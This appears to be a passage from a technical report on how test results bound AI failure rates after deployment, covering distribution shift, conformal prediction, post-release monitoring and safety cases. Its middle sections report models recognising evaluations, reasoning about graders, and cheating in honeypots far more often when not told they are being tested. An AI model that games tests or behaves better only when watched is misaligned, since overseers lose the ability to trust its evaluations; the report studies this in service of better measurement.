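Another advantage of deployment simulation is that its inputs don't look like tests. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked it to label each one as a test or as real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from every group of traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. The evaluations included coding tasks, mathematics questions and traps for scheming models. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled came from people trying out the model or doing school assignments.

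These percentages put a lower limit on the total variation distance between the evaluations and real use. The *data processing inequality* states that applying the same rule to draws from two distributions can't increase the total variation distance between them, even if the rule is random. The argument uses this twice:

1. The detector is a rule that turns a transcript into a label. The distance between the labels is at least 0.989 − 0.0538 = 0.935, so the distance between the transcripts is at least 0.935.
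2. GPT-5.2 is a rule that turns an input and its environment into a transcript. The same model produced both sets of transcripts, so the distance between the inputs with their environments is also at least 0.935.

In symbols,

0.935 ≤ TV(transcripts) ≤ TV(inputs and environments).

The input here must include the environment, because the detector may be responding to tools or files instead of the user's words.

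The M·TV correction for distribution shift makes the bound nearly vacuous at this distance. Even if a model never failed in the evaluation, the corrected upper bound on its deployment failure rate would be at least 93.5%. The true distance may be larger, since a better detector could separate the two groups more accurately.

This doesn't show that failure rates differ by close to 93.5 percentage points. The detector's reasoning suggests that it relied mainly on obvious formatting features, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. If the model's safety doesn't depend on these features, the model could fail 1% of the time in both settings, and the distance would still be 0.935.

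Simulated conversations were much closer to real ones. The detector labelled them as tests at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of its rate for real conversations, which is at most about 14%. The same calculation gives a lower limit of at most 0.09. This is encouraging, but the true value could be higher.

A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about being tested during a task. Williams and colleagues therefore also looked for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work. It appeared in 62% to 76% of transcripts from the two groups of alignment evaluations, but in 0.12% of real conversations. Explicit statements that the situation was an alignment test were less common, appearing in 1.2% to 26.8% of the evaluation transcripts and 0.018% of real conversations.

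### Does recognising a test change behaviour?

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models had lower success rates in the evaluations than in comparable situations in real use. This is the opposite of what one might expect if models behave better when they know they are being tested.

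Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's correct objective or an incorrect one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between these two conditions was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning. This suggests that some agents fail these tests because they misunderstand what the tests are for.

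A small experiment with another model suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task designed to tempt it into cheating. Its cheating rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line had little effect on Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a trap, so its low cheating rates on honeypots may understate how often it cheats elsewhere.

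The experiment took only a couple of days, the main result covers one environment, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with Hsu and Arnesen's, because the added line tells the model what the benchmark measures, which is more like stating the objective than only telling it that this is a test.

Recent system cards report how often models recognise tests, but that rate isn't enough to correct an evaluation score. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) makes this criticism of the card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator examine the model's internal activity in transcripts of its behavioural audit, and a judge scored each transcript for evaluation awareness. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a concrete choice, compared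 with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether these choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

Suppose a model recognises a test in 43% of runs, cheats in 7% of those and cheats in 34% of the others. Its score is

0.43 × 7% + 0.57 × 34% = 22.4%.

If the model never suspects a test in deployment and the tasks are otherwise the same, its cheating rate there is 34%. If recognising a test had no effect on its cheating, the score would be accurate even though the model recognised 43% of the tests. These numbers come from different models and only illustrate why testers need to measure how much awareness changes a model's behaviour, as well as how often it occurs.

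Developers acknowledge the problem. OpenAI revised the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publication to explain that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable across settings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both evaluation awareness and external validity (whether test results hold in other settings). The research organisation Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026) that its staff would spend six weeks at OpenAI examining how well the company's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking.

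### Scaffolds and answer formats

A deployed model often works inside a *scaffold*, software that splits up tasks, passes messages between copies of the model and connects it to tools. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, gave six models the same benchmark questions directly and through three scaffolds. The benchmarks covered social bias, truthfulness, appropriate refusals and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with the user's opinions. The study collected 62,808 responses and analysed 60,112 of them.

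| Scaffold | How it works | Average change in measured safety |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct | The model alternates between reasoning and using simple tools | −0.8 points |
| Multi-agent | A second copy of the model criticises the answer, and the first may revise it | −0.8 points |
| Map-reduce | The model splits the question into parts, answers them separately and combines the results | −7.3 points |

The changes for ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold were within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance as negligible. Map-reduce produced about one extra unsafe answer in every 14.

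The effect of map-reduce varies widely between models. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. A customer who uses only one of these models can't infer much from the average effect.

The scaffold seems to have changed the questions. Most of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question, so the copies of the model working on the parts answered open-ended questions. A final step then turned their answers back into a choice.

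Answer format affects safety scores even without a scaffold. In a separate experiment with five models, switching from multiple-choice to open-ended answers raised safety scores by 4.8 points for bias and 19.6 points for sycophancy. It also changed which model scored best on sycophancy, from GPT-5.2 to Claude Opus 4.6. Part of the effect may come from the grading, because a program extracted the multiple-choice answers while a language model judged the open-ended ones.

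The study measures how sensitive scores are to the environment, but it doesn't compare tests with real use. Its scaffolds were simple and had no access to external tools such as web search. Claude Opus 4.6 built most of the test software, although it was one of the six models tested. Excluding its results didn't change the main finding about map-reduce.

### Which model do customers get?

Even a perfect forecast for one version of a model can be wrong for customers who receive a different version. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, an ICML 2026 paper, reviews the public documentation of seven model developers and six companies that host models. None of the 13 gives outsiders enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system customers use.

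The paper also reports four small experiments. Behaviour varied between services that hosted DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single service, and over 30 days of repeated testing. Outsiders can't tell whether changes to the model, its instructions or its filters caused this variation. The paper's title overstates the audit's findings, because missing documentation doesn't prove that the evaluated and served models differ.

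In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reached a similar conclusion about nine developers and seven hosts. All nine developers offer model names with a date or version number, and seven publish quantitative safety results. But only two publish a central list of which version each general-purpose name currently points to. DeepSeek, for example, has offered a model under the name deepseek-chat since May 2024 and has replaced the underlying model several times. A customer who tested it in 2024 and kept using the same name would now be using a different model. Six developers' terms of service also restrict benchmarking or may discourage independent tests.

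Gringras had a similar problem while collecting data, and had to discard 2,000 responses on sycophancy because they came from Gemini 2.5 Pro instead of the intended model, Gemini 3 Pro.

Failure rates can also change while a product keeps the same model name. Williams and colleagues tracked weekly rates for three of the GPT-5 releases. For the typical category, the rate varied more within a release than between consecutive releases, although the largest changes came between releases. OpenAI changed its system prompts and made other adjustments during these periods, so the variation may reflect changes to the product as well as in what users asked. Williams and colleagues suggest basing forecasts on only the most recent conversations, because older ones may reflect conditions that no longer apply.

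## What can support a claim about behaviour after deployment?

A test result is evidence about deployment only when combined with an assumption about how much test and deployment conditions can differ. One such assumption is a limit on their total variation distance, but this is nearly useless at distances like the 0.935 between OpenAI's evaluations and real ChatGPT use. Other assumptions fit some deployments better, and some methods avoid assumptions about the shift by waiting until the model is in use.

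### Limiting how much likelier any input becomes

The *density ratio* w(z) is how many times likelier an item z is in deployment than in the evaluation. If w(z) is at most B for every item, then

R_dep = E_eval[w(z)·ℓ(f, z)] ≤ B·R_eval,

so the failure rate grows at most B-fold. By the rule of three, 10,000 clean test items limit the failure rate on D_eval to 0.03% with 95% confidence. If B = 50, the limit in deployment is 1.5%. Total variation distance can be as high as 0.98 when B = 50, so a correction based on that distance alone could allow a failure rate of 98%.

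For the office agent in the first section, the share of blocked tasks rose from 2% to 20%, so B = 10. Multiplying the agent's test failure rate of 0.5% by B gives a bound of 5%, which equals its failure rate in use because the agent fails only on the kind of task whose share grew most.

The bound breaks down if customers use the model in a way that the test never covered. Suppose 0.5% of real tasks involve a tool that the testers didn't have. The density ratio for those tasks is infinite, so no finite B exists. The developer can get around this by applying B to all but a fraction ε of uses and assuming that the model always fails on the rest:

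R_dep ≤ B·R_eval + ε.

With B = 50 and ε = 0.5%, the limit is 2.0%. But the developer now has to know what share of the model's future use will be of a new kind.

For a language model, data can show that an assumed B is too small but can't show that it is large enough. If any event is r times as likely in deployment as in the test, B must be at least r. One such event comes from the experiment that gave the lower limit of 0.935, in which GPT-5.2 tried to tell its own test transcripts from real ones. The rates that Williams and colleagues report imply that the label "real use" is at least 86 times as likely for a real conversation as for a transcript from those evaluations, so B is at least 86 if the environment counts as part of the input. The true value could be far higher, because a rare kind of use may be missing from both samples.

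### Importance weighting

A developer who knows the density ratio of every test item, and not only the maximum, can correct the score itself:

estimated R_dep = (1/m)·Σ w(z_i)·ℓ(f, z_i).

This average, like the weighted training loss of Cortes and colleagues, is correct in expectation if the two distributions have the same support. In the office example, each of the five failures gets a weight of 10, so the estimate is 50/1,000, or 5%.

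The drawback is variance. For yes-or-no failures, the variance of the estimate is

(E_eval[w²·ℓ] − R_dep²)/m,

which can be about B times the variance from grading m real tasks. The table compares three ways to choose 1,000 tasks for estimating the office agent's 5% failure rate.

| Choice of tasks | Share blocked | Weight of a blocked task | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original test | 2% | 10 | 2.2 points |
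| Random real tasks | 20% | 1 | 0.7 points |
| Real tasks, with blocked ones oversampled | 80% | 0.25 | 0.3 points |

Importance weighting works best in the last case, where the developer chooses the weights and so knows them exactly. Williams and colleagues suggest using it this way for rare failures, by sampling past conversations in which misbehaviour is more likely and then correcting for the bias this introduces. The correction does not account for differences between past and future conversations.

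The *effective sample size*, (Σw)²/Σw², is a popular heuristic for summarising the loss of precision (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019, *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*). It is 377 for the original office test, which is too optimistic for this agent because all its failures are among the tasks with large weights. The estimate for this agent is only as precise as one from 95 random real tasks.

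Relying on B can be just as misleading, because it can be too pessimistic. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) gives an example in which the ratio is about 21 for one group of inputs and 0.99 for all others. Scaling a bound by B then amounts to dividing the number of items by about 21, although the effective sample size falls by only about a sixth. B is still the relevant figure if the model fails mainly on that group.

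Developers rarely know the ratios for a language model, but they can estimate them by training a classifier to tell test prompts from deployment prompts and converting its probabilities into ratios. Given equal numbers of each, a 99% probability that a prompt comes from deployment means a ratio of 99, and 99.9% means 999, so an error of less than one percentage point can change the ratio about tenfold. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, consider it infeasible to estimate the ratios directly from text, so they use *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that represent a prompt's meaning. This makes estimation easier but ignores any difference between test and deployment prompts that the embeddings don't capture.

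### The worst case over a set of distributions

A developer who can't estimate the shift may still assume a limit on its size. *Distributionally robust* methods define a set of distributions around D_eval and find the model's highest failure rate on any of them. If D_dep belongs to the set, this rate is an upper limit on the failure rate in deployment.

Many such sets use an *f-divergence*, which measures how far the density ratios vary from 1. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is one example. Another is the chi-squared divergence, E_eval[(w − 1)²]. If a model's failure rate on D_eval is p, its highest failure rate on any distribution within a chi-squared divergence of ρ is

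p + √(ρ·p·(1 − p)),

provided this is no more than 1. The formula holds because the change in the failure rate equals the covariance between w and failure, which can't exceed the product of their standard deviations.

After 10,000 items with no failures, p is at most 0.03%. The limit in deployment is then 0.6% for ρ = 0.1, 1.8% for ρ = 1 and 5.5% for ρ = 10. For the office agent, ρ is 1.65 and the formula gives a limit of 9.6%. The true rate is 5%, and the limit is higher because the set includes shifts concentrated on exactly the tasks the agent fails.

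Sets based on these divergences exclude every distribution with a kind of input that D_eval lacks. A *Wasserstein* ball can include distributions with new inputs. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that inputs have to move to turn one into the other. Suppose every input from D_eval is at least a distance d from the nearest input on which the model fails. For a fraction y of inputs to become failures, the average distance moved must be at least y·d, so the failure rate is at most ρ/d for any distribution within Wasserstein distance ρ of D_eval.

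For example, suppose distance is the number of changed words. If deployment prompts differ from test prompts by half a word on average, and every failure is at least ten words from every test prompt, the failure rate is at most 5%. To use this bound, the developer would have to prove that no failure is closer. A search might find a closer failure, but a language model has too many possible prompts for a search to rule one out.

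The radius is hard to choose for any of these sets. If it is too small, D_dep may lie outside the set, and if it is too large, the certificate is vacuous. Awad and Atia (2022), in *Distributionally Robust Domain Adaptation*, point out that the radius of a Wasserstein ball has to grow with the dimension of the data. They use a different distance, which compares average features of the inputs, and derive a radius from m labelled test items, N unlabelled deployment inputs and a known cap B on the density ratio. If every feature vector has length at most 1, the radius is

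(√(B²/m + 1/N) + √(1/N))·(1 + √(2·ln(1/δ))).

With B = 50, m = N = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the radius is 1.76. Under the commonly used Gaussian version of the distance, no two distributions are more than 1.41 apart, so the set excludes no distributions. Reducing the radius to 0.1 would take about three million test items, even with unlimited deployment inputs. The formula also requires a value for B, which the developer can't confirm.

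A developer could instead measure how much usage changed between earlier releases and add a margin. That may be sensible, but it doesn't guarantee that the next change will be similar.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a guarantee about individual answers instead of a failure rate. It makes a model return a set of possible answers, in three steps:

1. The developer takes m calibration items with known answers and scores how badly the model's output fits each correct answer.
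2. They set a threshold that slightly more than 90% of the scores fall below.
3. For a new input, the system returns every answer whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the new item comes from the same distribution as the calibration items, the set contains the correct answer with probability at least 90%. A content filter could return "harmful", "harmless" or both, and pass the cases with both labels to a person. Even a poor model can meet this guarantee by returning large sets.

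Tibshirani and colleagues extended conformal prediction to changes in the inputs by weighting the calibration scores by their density ratios. In a test on measurements of noise from aircraft wings, an artificial shift in the inputs reduced the coverage of the ordinary method from 90.2% to 82.2%, and weighting by the true ratios raised it to 90.8%. The weighted method assumes that the correct answer to each input doesn't change and that the calibration distribution covers every kind of deployment input. More recent methods such as *KMM-CP* (2026) also rely on these conditions.

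The new input's own ratio also affects the result. With 1,000 calibration items of average weight 1 and a target of 90%, the method returns every possible answer for an input with a ratio above about 111. For a filter, this is quite a sensible way to handle an unfamiliar request, because a person will then review it.

Tibshirani and colleagues' guarantee averages over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) addresses coverage for the data the developer actually has, but still assumes that the ratios are known. *Sharp training-conditional coverage* extends its analysis to estimated ratios.

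Robust versions replace the known ratios with a set of possible shifts. Maxime Cauchois, John Duchi and colleagues developed one for f-divergences. By the chi-squared formula above, keeping 90% coverage for every shift within a radius of 1 requires a threshold that covers 99.2% of D_eval, which makes the prediction sets larger.

Lin and colleagues tested ordinary and weighted conformal prediction on 16 open language models. They used multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, which gave 272 subject pairs. For every model, the ordinary method's coverage fell well below the 90% target on some pairs. Their weighted version raised the median coverage for all 16 models and made the prediction sets only modestly larger.

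Lin and colleagues replaced the new input's weight with the largest calibration weight so that the method would return every possible answer less often. The guarantee is then 90% minus a term that depends on total variation distances between the scores. A developer can't measure this term without correct answers to deployment prompts. The method also needs unlabelled deployment prompts, and Lin and colleagues say open-ended answers would require new scores.

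Weighting the inputs doesn't help if the served model changes. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and trained models the same but changed the numerical precision of the models' weights and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads probability over its answers. In one comparison across eight small models, average coverage was 0.902 when calibration and deployment used the same settings and 0.639 when they differed. The lowest figure was 0.508.

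Doula and Mühlhäuser's simplest remedy is to calibrate separately for each of the 12 combinations of settings and use the highest threshold. This guarantees the target coverage if the deployed system uses any of those combinations. Developers can check which settings they deploy, so this assumption is much easier to verify than a limit on changes in user behaviour.

### Monitoring after release

Instead of limiting the failure rate before release, a developer can test during deployment whether it has risen too far. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, propose a test that works as follows:

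1. Before release, the developer computes an upper limit U on the failure rate on D_eval and chooses a tolerance.
2. After release, they grade uses as these arrive and keep updating a lower limit L_t on the average failure rate so far.
3. They raise an alarm if L_t exceeds U plus the tolerance.

The lower limit has to hold at all times at once, because a developer who checked an ordinary 95% limit every day would have many chances to raise a false alarm. Limits designed for continuous checking keep the probability of ever raising one below a chosen δ. The test assumes bounded losses and independent uses, but nothing about the shift, so the distribution can keep changing.

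However, the guarantee covers only false alarms. The alarm may come late or not at all, and a lack of alarms may mean that the developer has graded too few uses. The test also can't rule out harm in advance, because it detects a problem only after failures occur. The same techniques can give an upper limit on the failure rate so far, but this limit applies to the future only if use stays similar.

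Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, measured the delay for a small language model that answered questions. They introduced harder questions at step 200, and the average failure rate crossed the permitted level at step 280. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raised an alarm at about step 530.

Their own method raised the alarm at about step 500. It has another model grade many unlabelled answers, then uses a few correct labels to estimate and remove the grading model's average error. A better grading model leads to earlier alarms, but the limit on false alarms holds even if the grading model is poor. With one labelled and 15 unlabelled questions per step, the monitored model answered about 3,500 questions between crossing the permitted level and the alarm.

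Delays can be much longer for a product with a good record, because these tests track the average since release. Suppose an agent completes 100,000 tasks with a failure rate of 0.5%, and the rate then jumps to 5%. The average doesn't reach 2% until the agent has done another 50,000 tasks and failed 2,500 of them. To reduce this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every step and raising an alarm when any of the tests crosses its alarm threshold. The developer must then accept occasional false alarms.

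The test remains valid when labels arrive late, but failures continue while developers wait. At 10,000 uses a day and a failure rate of 5%, waiting a week for labels means 3,500 more failures. Missing labels are a bigger problem if they aren't missing at random. If labels come from customers' complaints, an agent that makes up convincing content will get few complaints, and so few labels. Developers can avoid this bias by grading a random sample of uses.

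*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) offers a test that needs no labels from deployment. Zhang and colleagues object that such tests require assumptions that are hard to validate. In their image experiment, a different label-free test failed to raise an alarm during the period they studied.

### Scored forecasts and staged release

A developer can also forecast failure rates before release and let others compare the forecasts with the rates observed after deployment. Williams and colleagues suggest that system cards include both the forecasts and the later checks. Publishing forecasts before release would keep developers from quietly dropping the ones that turned out wrong.

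A forecast from deployment simulation relies on the assumption that future use will resemble the sampled conversations, and it has no guarantee. A developer's track record could provide a weak guarantee. Suppose the developer records, for each release, the largest factor by which any failure rate exceeded its forecast. If the releases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the results is equally likely, then conformal prediction can treat each release as one data point. After k releases, the probability that the next release's factor will be larger than all the previous ones is at most 1/(k + 1).

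After three releases the probability is 25%, and it falls to 5% after 19. At the pace of the GPT-5 series, which had four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, 19 releases would take roughly three years. The releases also may not be exchangeable, because new models can do things that earlier ones couldn't. Williams and colleagues warn against treating their results as evidence that forecasts would hold after a sudden change in what models can do.

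Staged release limits the damage from a wrong forecast. The developer gives the model to a small group, checks how it behaves, and expands access if the results are good. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited internal use in ways the existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI paused access and later restored it in limited form, with closer monitoring. It also turned the failures into adversarial tests.

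A developer can use the rule of three to decide how fast to expand. If a stage has N graded uses with no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/N. At that rate, a next stage g times as large would have about 3g failures, however large N is. A tenfold expansion could therefore bring about 30 failures, and a doubling about 6.

This calculation assumes that the new users resemble the earlier ones. A company's own staff probably use a model very differently from the public, so the density ratio matters at every stage. Staged release is also suitable only for failures mild enough that the developer can accept some and learn from them.

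### A statistical bound inside a safety case

A safety case can combine several of these methods. The table shows how a developer might argue that an office agent will make up content in at most 2% of customers' tasks next month.

| Premise | Possible evidence | Limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent passed 10,000 independent test tasks | Test records | 0.03% of test tasks, as graded |
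| The grader catches at least half of all failures | A trial with planted failures | 0.06% of test tasks |
| Apart from 0.5% of uses, no task is more than 25 times likelier in use | Past logs and a forecast of new uses | 2.0% of real tasks |
| Customers get the tested system, and it behaves no worse outside tests | Version records and deployment simulation | 2.0% of customers' tasks |

The statistical bound supplies only the 0.03%. The other premises raise the limit nearly seventyfold, mostly because of the premise about density ratios, which the developer can't fully check. The 95% confidence applies only to the test result. If the developer is 95% confident in each of the four premises, their confidence in the conclusion could be as low as 80%. The argument should also include monitoring, since any of the premises could become false after release.

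A stability bound could support two parts of the argument. It could replace the test result for a component that has no held-out test set, if the component's training is simple enough to analyse. It could also support the claim that customers get the tested system after a small update, because it limits how much changing a few training examples can alter the average loss on any distribution, including D_dep. Neither use supports the premise about density ratios.

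In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. But it acknowledges that AI safety cases will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because models become complex in new ways as they grow more capable.

### Formal guarantees or better forecasts?

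In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and colleagues argue that developers of high-stakes systems should provide a mathematical description of the world, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and either a checkable proof that the system meets the specification under that description or a checkable bound on the probability that it fails to. Their main reason is that testing covers only some of the situations a system may meet, whereas a proof covers every situation the description allows.

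Critics focus on the description of the world, which plays the same role as the assumptions about shift in this section. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that nobody can model the physical world in enough detail for strong proofs about how an AI system will affect it. A proof based on an inaccurate description might give a false sense of security.

Podkopaev and Ramdas also want guarantees, but from much weaker assumptions. They object to relying only on point estimates of a model's performance, which ignore uncertainty. Their test's guarantee doesn't require a model of the shift, but the test can warn a developer only after the failures have begun.

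Williams and colleagues argue for empirical forecasting, although they don't argue against formal guarantees. They value forecasts that a developer can check against real use. Errors can then show what to fix, as they did with the simulated environment. A bound based on an assumed B gives much less such feedback, because the failure rate can stay below the bound even when the assumption is false.

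Forecasting seems the better use of effort for failures that happen several times in 100,000 replies. Developers can observe such failures soon after release, and a forecast within a factor of two is more useful than a valid upper limit that is a hundred times too high.

Forecasting is much weaker for catastrophic failures, because these may be too rare to appear in a simulation. Statistical certificates have the same problem, as the rule of three shows. The case for formal proof is strongest for these failures, especially when the proof is about the software around the model. A proof that a sandbox blocks all network access would hold for every input, so it wouldn't depend on D_dep. However, the real software and hardware would have to match the proof's description of them.
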